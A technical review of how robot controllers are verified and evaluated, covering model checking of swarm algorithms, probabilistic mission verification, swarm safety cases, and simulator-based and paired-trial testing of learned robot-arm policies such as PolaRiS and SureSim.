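Model checking produces such a proof automatically. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. A program then checks whether the property holds in every sequence of steps from every permitted starting state. If it doesn't, the program prints a sequence that violates it, called a counterexample. A simulator follows only one sequence per run, so it can easily miss a violation.

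Most of these properties concern time, so engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds a few symbols to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". Let *c*₁ stand for "robot 1 is in radio contact with the swarm". Then □*c*₁ means that robot 1 never loses contact, and ◇*c*₁ means that it has contact at least once. □◇*c*₁ means that robot 1 may lose contact any number of times but always regains it.

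### A swarm that should stay together

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked this property for the alpha algorithm, a program that the roboticist Julien Nembrini wrote to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. A robot drives forward as long as it detects at least α other robots. If the number falls below α, it turns around and heads back. Once it regains contact it turns in a random direction, so that the swarm doesn't collapse in on itself. For three robots, the property is

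□◇*c*₁ ∧ □◇*c*₂ ∧ □◇*c*₃

where ∧ means "and".

In the model, the robots move on a square grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot occupies one square, faces one of four directions and is either driving normally or trying to return. Its radio reaches the eight surrounding squares, and α is 1. Dixon and colleagues tried four rules for how the robots take their steps.

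| How the robots move | Two robots (5×5 to 8×8 grids) | Three robots (5×5 and 6×6 grids) |
|---|---|---|
| All at the same time | Property holds | Property fails |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| One at a time, in any order within each round | Fails | Fails |
| At any pace, as long as every robot keeps getting turns | Fails | Fails |

In the counterexample for three robots that all move at the same time, robots 1 and 2 are in the same column and both head north. Robot 3 starts beside robot 1 but heads south, so after one step it is two squares away and out of range. It turns around and follows, but it moves at the same speed as the others and never closes the gap. Robots 1 and 2 don't turn back because they still detect each other, and one neighbor is enough when α is 1. Raising α to 2 or doubling the radio range didn't prevent failures with three robots. Nembrini had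 already identified the underlying weakness and written an improved algorithm to overcome it.

These swarms are tiny because the number of states grows so fast with each added robot. On a 5×5 grid, one robot has 25 squares, 4 directions and 2 modes, which makes 200 states. Each state of one robot can occur with each state of another, so two robots have 200², or 40,000, and three have 8 million. A fourth would make it 1.6 billion. For 40 robots, a typical number in earlier simulations of this algorithm, it would be about 10⁹². Enlarging the grid increases the number of states more slowly. Going from 5×5 to 8×8 multiplies the count for three robots by about 17, while adding one robot to the 5×5 grid multiplies it by 200.

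In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015), Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues later reduced the number of arrangements to check. They recorded each robot's position relative to one reference robot, so that shifted or rotated copies of the same arrangement counted only once. This cut one check of three robots on a 6×6 grid from almost ten hours to seven minutes.

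Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, looked for a cutoff, a swarm size beyond which adding robots can't change whether a property holds. For a 5×5 grid with α set to 2 and no collision avoidance, they found a cutoff of three. The property they checked fails for three robots, so it also fails for every larger swarm in that model. A direct check of seven robots ran out of time.

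A failed check shows that at least one sequence violates the property, but not how often this would happen. The counterexample above also depends on all three robots having exactly the same speed. A real robot slightly faster than the others would eventually catch up, and a slower one would fall farther behind.

The result for two robots depends even more on the model. Dixon and colleagues had expected the last rule in the table to be the most realistic, since real robots don't share a clock, but it lets one robot take hundreds of steps before another moves. They settled on simultaneous steps because real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their radio contact several times per step. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing which rule gave a positive result. Antuña and colleagues left out simultaneous steps because that rule lets two robots swap squares, which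 is physically impossible. In their more detailed model, two robots moving in a fixed order on a 5×5 grid satisfied the property, which they had not done in the earlier model. Antuña and colleagues left open whether either model was wrong.

### A search mission with measured errors

The swarm models contain no measurements of a real robot's errors. By contrast, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, present a method for calculating how likely a behavior-based mission is to succeed when sensing and movement are uncertain. They had in mind missions that may allow only one attempt, such as sending a robot into an evacuated building to find a biological weapon.

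An operator designs the mission in a graphical program called MissionLab by drawing behaviors, such as "go to this point", and triggers that switch between them, such as "at the goal". In the formal model, each behavior becomes a loop. The loop for reaching a point reads the robot's position, ends if the goal is close enough, and otherwise sends a speed to the motors and repeats. The robot model is another loop, which takes the commanded speed and direction, adds random errors and returns a new position. A program combines the loops into one equation for each step. For movement along a line, it is roughly

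new position = position + [*k* × (goal − position) + error] × time step

where *k* sets how strongly the robot responds to its distance from the goal. Because the error is random, the program keeps track of a probability distribution over positions and updates it at every step. It doesn't have to list every state, so it avoids the explosion that limited the swarm checks. The mission passes if the robot is likely enough to reach its goal in time, for example if

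P(|*p*(*t*) − *L*| < ε) ≥ 0.8 for some *t* < *T*

At some time *t* before the deadline *T*, the robot's position *p* must have at least an 80 percent chance of being within a distance ε of the goal *L*.

The researchers based the error distributions on measurements of a four-wheeled Pioneer 3-AT robot on an indoor surface. They then compared the predictions with physical runs of two missions.

In the first mission, the robot had to drive up a ramp, enter a building through a loading dock, travel down a hallway about 40 meters long and turn a corner into a room. It followed five waypoints, estimated its position from its own movements and had no active obstacle avoidance. The program calculated success probabilities of 0.91, 0.99, 0.81, 0.99 and 0.99 for the five legs, which multiply to a predicted success rate of about 72 percent. The real robot succeeded in 28 of 40 runs, or 70 percent.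 Most failures occurred at the corner near the third waypoint, where the predicted probability of success was lowest, so the designer could also use the calculation to see which part of the mission to improve.

In the second mission, the robot had 60 seconds to find and approach a red bucket in a room of about 10 by 12 meters. It wandered around until its camera detected the bucket, then approached it. The predicted success rate was 85 percent, and the robot succeeded in 88 of 106 runs, or 83 percent.

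The agreement is impressive, but the tests were not very demanding. A result of 28 successes out of 40 is compatible with true success rates from about 55 to 82 percent, so a much less accurate prediction could also have passed. The model of the first mission had no walls, yet most of the real robot's failures came from getting stuck at a corner. The prediction may have worked because a robot that drifts far enough to miss the waypoint also tends to hit the corner, but that might not be true in a building with wider hallways. Multiplying the five probabilities treats the legs as independent, although an error in the robot's estimated position carries over from one leg to the next.

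For both missions, the researchers translated the MissionLab program into the formal language by hand, so a translation error could have made the result correct for a different program from the one they meant to check. Newer tools reduce this risk. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents an automatic translator for behavior trees, a common type of controller that uses a branching structure to choose which behavior runs next. Engineers can check the resulting formal model and then run that same model on the robot, but they still need a separate model of the physical world.

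### AERoS and the cloakroom

A sound proof covers only the properties it was written to check. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) propose a process for choosing those properties and combining proofs with other evidence that a swarm is acceptably safe. They adapted it from existing guidance for machine learning because robot safety standards covered individual robots, not hazards that arise from a group. Their example is a swarm that collects, stores and returns jackets at public events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

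| Stage | What the engineers do | Example from the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Identify hazards for the swarm as a whole | Robots could block an important path |
| Safety requirements | Turn the hazards into measurable limits | Fewer than 10 percent of robots stand still outside the delivery area at any time |
| Data | Decide what the tests must cover and record | Simulations include communication faults and floors that slope by up to 20 degrees |
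| Behavior design | Find rules for single robots that produce the right group behavior | A speed limit reduces hard collisions |
| Verification | Choose a method to check each requirement | Tests for motor faults, a probabilistic model for robots that stand still |
| Deployment | List likely differences between testing and use, then test the finished system | Trials in a controlled storage area, with a way to shut down the whole swarm |

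After each stage, the engineers write an argument that links the evidence to a safety claim. Together the six arguments form a safety case, which a reviewer can challenge step by step.

Numerical requirements are easier to check, but some of the examples can't practically be tested. One allows less than one collision above 0.5 meters per second in a day without faults. Another limits the increase in such collisions to less than 0.1 percent when half of the robots have motor faults. If the swarm normally has at most one such collision a day, that is less than one extra collision in 1,000 days. The 2023 paper also doesn't take a swarm through all six stages.

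In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) later applied some of the requirements to five real robots, each 25 centimeters across, in a 3.7-meter square arena. The robots searched for three carriers and brought them to a delivery area. They were never to enter a red zone in front of a fire exit, and only one at a time was allowed to enter a buffer around it.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a detailed one, each covering 200 simulated seconds. They built probabilistic models from the averaged records and checked about 55 properties with the PRISM model checker. The models violated the fire-exit rule, and so did the physical robots in five trials.

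| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |

All the methods showed that the swarm broke the rule, but this was easy to predict because the robots moved at random, had no instruction to avoid the exit, and worked on a floor where the red zone covered about 11 percent of the area. The formal models also added little independent evidence because the researchers built them from simulation records. A fault that never appeared in the simulations would probably be missing from the models too.

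### Whether a proof about a model says anything about a robot

The main objection to all this work is that a proof concerns a model, and the robot may behave differently. Defenders of the work reply that measurements and physical runs test the model, but how well this answers the objection depends on the tests. In the building mission, they covered the predicted success rate and, less formally, the predicted weak point. The cloakroom trials confirmed that the robots broke the rule, but the robots crowded the buffer for four times as long as the simulator predicted. An engineer who improved the controller only until the violations disappeared in simulation might still have robots blocking the fire exit.

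Even if the model needs physical runs to support it, it can be reused once it is calibrated. After measuring the Pioneer's errors, the researchers could calculate the odds for a new route without driving it 40 times, provided the robot and floor were similar. A proof can also cover rare sequences that 40 runs would probably miss.

Model checking is particularly useful for finding faults, because engineers can test a counterexample without trusting the model that produced it. Dixon and colleagues ran the starting positions and settings from their counterexamples in a separate simulator without the small grid, and saw the same kinds of failure. They could have tried the same starts on real robots. A positive result is harder to confirm. For example, the proof that two robots always regain contact depends on their moving simultaneously, and successful runs can't rule out a failure caused by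 slightly different timing.

Comparing several methods can expose some errors of this kind, as it did in the cloakroom. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes similar cross-checks for human-robot teams, using simulations and physical experiments. It lists extending these checks beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem.

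## PolaRiS and similar tests: predicting how a learned policy will do on a real robot

Engineers can prove properties of a controller that consists of a few rules or equations. The learned policies that move robot arms today are far too large for such proofs, so developers have to test their reliability by running them on robots or in simulators.

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models. To make one, a developer takes a neural network that already handles images and text and trains it further on demonstrations of manipulation tasks. The finished policy receives the latest camera images and an instruction such as "put the banana in the bowl", and outputs the arm's movements for the next second or so. It then takes new images and repeats until the task is done or time runs out. Training datasets can be very large. Xiaomi (2026) trained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model on 100,000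 hours of recordings made without a robot, and then on several kinds of robot data, including more than 7,200 hours from real homes.

Testing such a policy on a robot is slow, partly because someone has to put the objects back after every trial. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test station that holds the lights, cameras and arms in fixed positions and shows the operator where each object belongs. Even with this station, 180 trials of one policy took 202 minutes. At that rate, testing ten versions of a policy, with ten trials per version on each of 100 tasks, would take almost eight days without a break.

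Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that many studies use only 20 to 40 trials. With so few trials, a policy's true success rate could lie anywhere in a wide range, and the trials cover only the objects and tables that the laboratory happened to use.

### Arm policies in late 2026

Robot policies improved quickly in the second half of 2026. Playground, a company that evaluates them, has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), it reports that the best policy now completes 43 percent of the benchmarks' tasks at least 80 percent of the time. Three months earlier the figure was 25 percent, and a year before that it was 17 percent. General language models now rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground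 attributes the recent jump to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Both of those models scored zero on manipulation in Robots' Last Exam, a set of tests based on jobs such as making milk tea and coffee, according to *具身操控双双封0！* (2026) on the Chinese news site 新浪科技. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96 percent of the time on a Mercedes production line, according to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！* (2026) on the technology site 智东西. That rate would still mean 40 failures per 1,000 parts. In other tests, the same model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52 percent. An earlier model had never managed either task.

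With results this uneven, a policy's average score says little about how it will do on a particular task in a particular room.

### RoboArena's blind comparisons

One response is to share the work of testing on real robots. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organized tests at seven institutions that had the same standard set-up, called DROID. It consists of an arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more camera beside the arm.

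In each comparison, a central server assigns two policies to an evaluator without identifying them. The evaluator sets up a scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from the same starting arrangement. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and records which one did better and why. Evaluators can choose any scene and task, so the tests cover far more situations than a fixed list would.

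A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is to give each policy a strength θ and assume that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A and B are equally strong, A wins half the time, and if A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A wins about 73 percent of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded preferences. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because when both policies fail at a very hard task, we learn little about which is better.

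The evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. For each comparison, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 runs and gave them a reference ranking. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This result is somewhat biased toward RoboArena, because the reference used the same tasks as the pairwise comparisons, while the conventional test used its own. Still, it suggests that a short, fixed list of tasks can produce a poor ranking of general-purpose policies.

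RoboArena still requires a robot and a person for every run. It also isn't designed to vary one condition at a time, and its ranking doesn't show how often the best policy succeeds.

### PolaRiS: a simulated copy of the room

Simulators could take over much of this work if their scores agreed with those from real robots. SIMPLER, from 2024, was an early attempt to evaluate policies trained on real robots in simulation. It matched the simulated arm's movements to the real arm's and placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. It ranked the policies of the time in the same order as tests on real robots. But a background photograph is correct for only one camera position, and most newer policies also use a camera on the wrist, which moves with the arm.

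Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PolaRiS*, rebuild the whole scene in three dimensions instead:

1. Someone films the room for two to five minutes. The robot needs a separate film, but only once.
2. A program represents the scene as a large number of small colored disks, adjusted until they reproduce the frames of the film. This technique, called Gaussian splatting, can then show the room from new angles. The program also derives solid surfaces, which the physics simulator needs to calculate contact.
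3. The program attaches the robot's disks to the parts of the simulated arm, so that they move with its joints.
4. Another program generates three-dimensional models of the objects from photographs.
5. The user arranges everything in the simulator and defines how to score a run.

A new scene typically takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and less than an hour in total.

The copies look realistic, but the simulated scores of unmodified policies didn't match the real ones closely enough to rank the policies accurately. Jain and colleagues think this is mainly due to small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects. They therefore recorded about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes and briefly trained each policy further, for 1,000 steps, on a mixture of 10 percent simulated and 90 percent original data. They call this co-training. None of these scenes or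 objects appear in the test, so the policy adapts to simulated images without practicing the test tasks.

As a result, the simulator tests a slightly altered copy of the policy that runs on the robot. The comparison works only if the extra training helps all policies about equally, and the benefits weren't quite equal. One policy, built on PaliGemma, a network with no earlier training on robot data, did worse in the simulator than its performance on the real robot would suggest.

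For the main comparison, Jain and colleagues tested five policies in six scenes. They ran each policy in each scene 20 times physically (600 runs in total) and 50 times in simulation (1,500 runs in total). Including tests of variants of the method, they made more than 93,000 simulated runs. A run earned partial credit for steps such as reaching an object, lifting it and putting it in the right place.

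The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.83 and was at least 0.81 in every scene. The preprint, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reported an average of 0.9. The published version states that the real scores came from policies without the extra training, which is the relevant comparison for anyone who wants to use the original policy.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same policies on LIBERO, a popular benchmark with hand-built scenes. Nearly all succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of its tasks, although some performed well on real robots and others poorly. PolaRiS also remained fairly predictive when its physics was inaccurate. When the researchers randomly changed friction and mass by up to 20 percent and the arm's motor-control settings by up to 10 percent, every policy scored lower, but the correlation with real-robot performance was still at least 0.76.

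### What a correlation of 0.83 leaves out

A correlation coefficient measures how closely the points on a graph of simulated against real scores follow a straight line. If *x* is a policy's simulated score, *y* its real score, and *x̄* and *ȳ* the averages over all policies, then

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Suppose three policies succeed in 30, 60 and 90 percent of simulated runs, but only 10, 20 and 30 percent of real ones. The simulated scores differ from their average by −30, 0 and 30, and the real scores by −10, 0 and 10. The top of the fraction is 300 + 0 + 300, or 600. The bottom is the square root of 1,800 × 200, which is also 600, so *r* is exactly 1, a perfect correlation. Yet the simulator overstates every policy's success rate threefold. A developer could safely use it to choose the best of the three, but a customer who expected that policy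 to succeed 90 percent of the time would see it succeed only 30 percent of the time.

Jain and colleagues also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure considers the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate. It then averages these differences over all policies. In the example, the measure is zero. If the second policy really succeeded 30 percent of the time and the third 20 percent, the three differences would be 0, 10 and 10 points, for an average of about 7, and *r* would fall to 0.5. Confusing two nearly equal policies adds little to the measure, which is sensible because choosing the worse one would make little difference. But the measure doesn't penalize a simulator for overestimating every policy's success. PolaRiS was designed to rank policies, and Jain and colleagues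 acknowledge that its absolute scores leave a lot of room for improvement.

The results also come from only five policies, four of them from Physical Intelligence's π0 family. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the runs, so they show how much luck in individual runs affected the result, but not how well PolaRiS would rank a sixth policy of a different design.

The same caution applies to the study's most striking figure, a correlation of 0.98 between PolaRiS scores and RoboArena's progress scores. It covers only four policies, because RoboArena had not tested the fifth. By a standard approximation, 0.98 from four points is compatible with an underlying correlation as low as 0.33. The PolaRiS scenes also contain only rigid objects, while RoboArena's evaluators could ask a robot to fold a cloth. Jain and colleagues recommend PolaRiS for quick, cheap estimates during development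 and don't expect it to replace physical tests entirely.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

SureSim, a method from Badithela and colleagues, corrects for the absolute error. It uses a small number of physical trials to measure how far off the simulator is on average, then subtracts that error. The method applies prediction-powered inference, a general statistical technique.

The researchers first draw a large number of situations at random, each with a particular object in a particular place, and run the policy in all of them in simulation. They then pick some of these situations at random and set them up on the real robot as well. If *M* is the number of simulated situations, *n* the number of pairs, *f* a simulated score and *y* a real one, the estimate of the policy's real average is

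estimate = (1/*M*) Σ_all *f* + (1/*n*) Σ_pairs (*y* − *f*)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 percent of 1,000 simulated runs. In the 50 situations that researchers also tried on the robot, it succeeded 60 percent of the time in reality and 78 percent in simulation. The simulator overestimated success by 18 points there, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 18, or 62 percent. This is slightly higher than the 60 percent from the real runs alone because the 50 situations were a little harder than average, as their lower simulated score indicates.

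The correction doesn't require an accurate simulator, but with an inaccurate one the estimate may be no more precise than one from the real runs alone, or even less precise. In the example, the 50 real runs alone have a margin of error of about 14 points. If the policy also succeeded in simulation every time it succeeded on the robot, the corrected estimate would have a margin of about 11 points. If simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, the margin would be about 18 points.

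Badithela and colleagues tested both situations with an arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. The first policy had learned from demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 more simulated ones, the correlation between real and simulated scores within pairs was 0.72. The 90 percent confidence interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, narrowed from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim reached that width with over 25 percent fewer physical trials than physical testing alone would have needed.

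The second policy was a version of π0 trained further on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20 percent of the physical trials. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim was no better than using the real trials alone. The simulator correctly predicted that this position would be harder than the rest, but it couldn't predict the smaller differences among the other three.

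More simulated runs help only up to a point, because they reduce the uncertainty in the simulated average, while the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of pairs. For π0 with four starting positions, the improvement leveled off within 5,000 additional simulated runs.

The confidence interval's guarantee requires that all the situations be drawn independently from the range in which the policy will work, and that the researchers choose at random which ones to try on the robot. If they choose objects that are easy to set up, the correction measures the simulator's error on those objects and may be wrong for the rest. Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully meet these requirements because no large collection of real objects with matching digital models existed. They took their additional simulated objects from an online library and filtered them to resemble the real ones.

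PolaRiS and SureSim could complement each other, since SureSim's correction works with scores from any simulator, even one that tests a slightly altered copy of the policy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines similar methods, using Gaussian splatting to copy real scenes and paired trials to correct the simulated scores.

### Generated video instead of physics

A video-generating network can simulate a robot's surroundings without the object models and physics engine that even a scanned scene needs. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, trained Google's Veo 2 video model further on robot recordings. Given the current camera images and the arm's planned positions, the model generates the images that the robot's four cameras would record next. The policy responds to these images with new movements, and the loop continues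 for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

The researchers compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy. The model ranked the versions accurately and correctly predicted which changes to a scene would reduce success the most. Unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by a different background, and extra soft toys on the table had the smallest. For one policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

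Generated video can also reveal dangerous behavior without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers recreated both scenes with props and a real robot, and saw the same behavior. This search can find faults but can't show that a policy is safe, since people have to think of the scenes and the model has to generate them correctly.

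Jain and colleagues got much worse results from a different video model, Ctrl-World. It often generated impossible events when the gripper touched an object, and it clearly misranked policies. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Jain and colleagues used Ctrl-World, an openly available model, in a more varied set of scenes, while Veo was trained further on a large robot dataset and tested on five tabletop tasks with one kind of robot. Veo also generates impossible events, though the problem is milder. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

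### Which simulators agree with robots

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests several simulators against the same robots, comparing 11,800 simulated runs with 1,115 physical ones across five policies and nine tabletop tasks. It changes one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the position of objects, and checks whether each simulator still ranks the policies correctly. The table gives the rank correlation, where 1 means the simulator and the robots put the policies in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

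| Simulator | Changed appearance | Changed layout | Reworded instruction | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

REALM (Snoek, Sivic and Petrik, 2025) had the best average, but each of the three simulators was best for at least one kind of change. With only five policies, swapping two adjacent policies in the ranking lowers a perfect score by 0.1, so small differences in the table mean little. SIMPLER's low scores fit Jain and colleagues' view that it no longer predicts the performance of recent policies well.

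REALM also came closest to showing which changes lowered success the most on the real robots. There, new objects had the largest effect, followed by a new layout, while changes in appearance hardly lowered success. VLA-Arena exaggerated the effect of layout, so a developer who relied on it might have worked on the wrong weakness.

A little extra training on simulated data raised REALM's average from 0.70 to 0.875, but too much made the policies fit particular movements and hid how well they generalized. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that agreement was best after about 1,000 training steps and fell when training went on for much longer. The June study used data from the tasks under test, while Jain and colleagues got about equally good results with data from unrelated scenes, which saves a developer from collecting new demonstrations for every scene.

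A simulator can need realistic images to evaluate a policy even if varied geometry is more useful for training one, which explains two results that seem to conflict. Jain and colleagues tested policies trained only on real images in PolaRiS and traced most of the error to visual differences. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them in more than 10,000 physical trials. They found that varying the table height and camera position during training helped more than varying textures and lighting.

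Jin and colleagues also got better transfer when they changed the randomized features at every step than when they changed them once per run, which goes against Jakobi's advice to vary unreliable features between trials. They suggest that constant change directs the policy's attention to the objects that matter. The disagreement with Jakobi may also come from the training method, since an evolved controller can gain from using changes at every step as a cue, while a policy that copies recorded movements can't.

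RoboDojo shows how far simulated and real rankings can diverge when the tasks don't match. It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones, and ten policies were tested on both. The published average scores give a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the two. InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth of the ten in simulation and second on the robots. Chen and colleagues didn't design the two sets of tasks as matched pairs, and the physical tests used three kinds of arm while the simulator had only one. The difference in rankings is therefore weak evidence against the simulator, but it is a good reason not to choose a policy for one task based on its simulated ranking on other tasks.

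The physical tests also exposed behavior that a score doesn't measure. One policy, DM0, scored close to zero in simulation and zero on the robots. Erratic movements in a simulator only lower the score, but on the robots DM0 moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or intervene.

The best policies succeeded in 8.8 percent of RoboDojo's simulated trials and 12.8 percent of its physical ones, while people steering the robots succeeded in 76 and 100 percent. These scores date from July 3, 2026, and newer policies have since beaten them. By October, the company Robotera said its VPP2 model led the simulated ranking, as Le Fil Robotique reported in *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026).

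### Compared with the earlier predictors

Like the pseudo-reality that the Brussels swarm researchers used, PolaRiS tests a controller in a simulator that the controller did not adapt to during design. The main difference is that the Brussels networks evolved in a simulator, while most of the arm policies learned from recordings of real movements and encounter the simulator only during the brief co-training, so they have had far less opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors.

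This may be one reason why PolaRiS could rank policies from the same family, while the second simulator in Brussels did no better than chance with evolved networks. But the five arm policies also differed widely in ability, and one was an early version of another, so they were probably easier to rank than ten networks produced by the same evolutionary method.

SureSim is closer to the Paris group's transferability approach, but it estimates one average error across a range of situations instead of a separate error for each gait. It adds a confidence interval that is valid with few trials, which the Paris method didn't provide. However, it can't identify the situations in which the policy fails. If a policy drops every glass cup, and glass cups are 2 percent of the objects, those failures will barely lower the corrected average.

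Scanning also makes it practical to test a policy in a simulated copy of the place where it will work. With PolaRiS, someone with a camera can copy a particular kitchen in under an hour, although the copy can't reliably reproduce soft objects or complicated contact.

The selection problem returns if developers use quick tests to decide which version of a policy to keep. Atreya and colleagues warn that any measure can stop being informative once people optimize for it. Since new scenes take little time to make, a developer can test the chosen version in scenes that weren't used to choose it, and then on the robot.

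## Old methods tried on today's learned policies: varied conditions, fallback controllers and internal analysis

A good simulator can predict how a learned policy will do in a scene that someone has scanned or built, but a robot in daily use also encounters rooms, objects and floors that nobody has tested. Researchers in the 1990s had the same problem on a smaller scale. They varied the conditions during training, looked for conditions in which the controller failed, kept simpler behaviors running underneath it, and analyzed its internal workings. Engineers now try all four methods on learned policies, but the networks are millions of times larger and some of the old assumptions no longer hold.

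### Randomized training without a base set

Domain randomization means training a policy in simulations whose physics and appearance vary at random. Aljalbout and colleagues list textures, lighting, sensor noise, masses and delays among the features engineers vary. As in Jakobi's minimal simulations, a policy can do well in every version only if it doesn't depend on the details of any one. Jin and colleagues explain that the simulated conditions don't have to match the real ones, but should cover a range that includes them.

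Jakobi's rules required the designer to list the base set, the features a behavior may depend on, before varying everything else widely. Jakobi could write such a list because his robots sensed so little. Even for the gantry robot's camera, he needed only a few facts about brightness.

Nobody can do this for a policy that takes raw images. The camera in Jin and colleagues' experiments has 640 by 480 pixels, so each image contains 921,600 color values. To list the base set, a designer would have to specify which patterns in those values the policy may use to find a cup, such as its outline, a highlight on the rim or its shadow on the table. But training selects the patterns, and the designer doesn't know which ones. The designer can't randomize everything else either, because a feature nobody thought of stays fixed. Aljalbout and colleagues note that many simulators leave out lens flare, color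 fringes and the distortion that some cameras produce when things move.

Jin and colleagues tested how well randomization works without a base set. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks. They varied up to five features: table height, camera position, background, lighting and clutter. Then they ran the policies on a real robot, with no real training data for these tasks. The last column of the table gives results for simulated scenes with unfamiliar versions of the same five features.

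| Task | Real robot, nothing varied | Real robot, table height varied | Real robot, all five varied | Simulation, all five varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two bowls | 26.2% | 49.6% | 63.1% | 65% |
| Press a bell | 2.7% | 36.9% | 49.7% | 54% |
| Place an empty cup | 5.4% | 24.8% | 41.0% | 44% |
| Handle two bottles | 1.5% | 15.4% | 23.8% | 52% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0.0% | 6.5% | 11.5% | 49% |

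For the bowls, the bell and the cup, the real success rate was within 5 percentage points of the simulated one, so the five features probably cover most of what differed between the simulator and the laboratory. For the bottles and the hammer, the policy succeeded about half the time in simulation and much less often on the robot. Something outside the five features must matter for these objects, plausibly physical contact, since none of the five changes how objects grip, slip or bounce. In Jakobi's terms the list was incomplete, but the researchers could discover this only by running the robot.

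The training method mattered about as much as the variation. When Jin and colleagues trained a version of the policy further by reinforcement learning in a simulator without randomization, its average success rate on the real robot rose from 5.6 to 33.4 percent. Adding randomization to that stage raised the average to 42.8 percent, though the success rate on the hammer task was still only 16.2 percent.

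When engineers can name the physical quantities that matter, varying them helps more. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one group of variations at a time. Success fell below 70 percent without varied soil or without varied obstacle properties, and to about 80 percent without varied camera settings. Varying only irrelevant features, such as where the obstacle started, gave much worse results. This supports Jakobi's rule that the base set needs variation too. The tests ran in a simulator, so they can't show whether real soil varies in ways the simulated soil didn't.

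### Gaps that a simulator cannot express

Randomization also misses physical effects that the simulator has no means of producing. An engineer can vary the friction of a rigid simulated floor from 0.6 to 1.4 times its usual value, but no amount of friction makes the floor sink under a foot. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, express this limit mathematically. They show that changing a simulator's parameters *p* affects a robot in the same way as adding an extra torque at its joints:

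effective torque = commanded torque + τ(*s*; *p*)

Here *s* is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The simulator's equations determine the form of τ, and randomizing *p* only selects among the torques that this form allows. If no value of *p* can produce the difference between the real robot and the simulated one, widening the range of *p* won't help.

Cha and colleagues therefore replaced τ with a small, untrained neural network. The program draws the network's connection strengths at random at the start of each simulated run and, as in Jakobi's recipe, keeps them fixed until the run ends, so the simulated robot is wrong in a different way each time. The network can add up to 50 newton-meters of torque at a joint, depending on how the robot is moving. Half of the simulated robots get no extra torque, because the policy needs some undisturbed practice to learn a proper gait.

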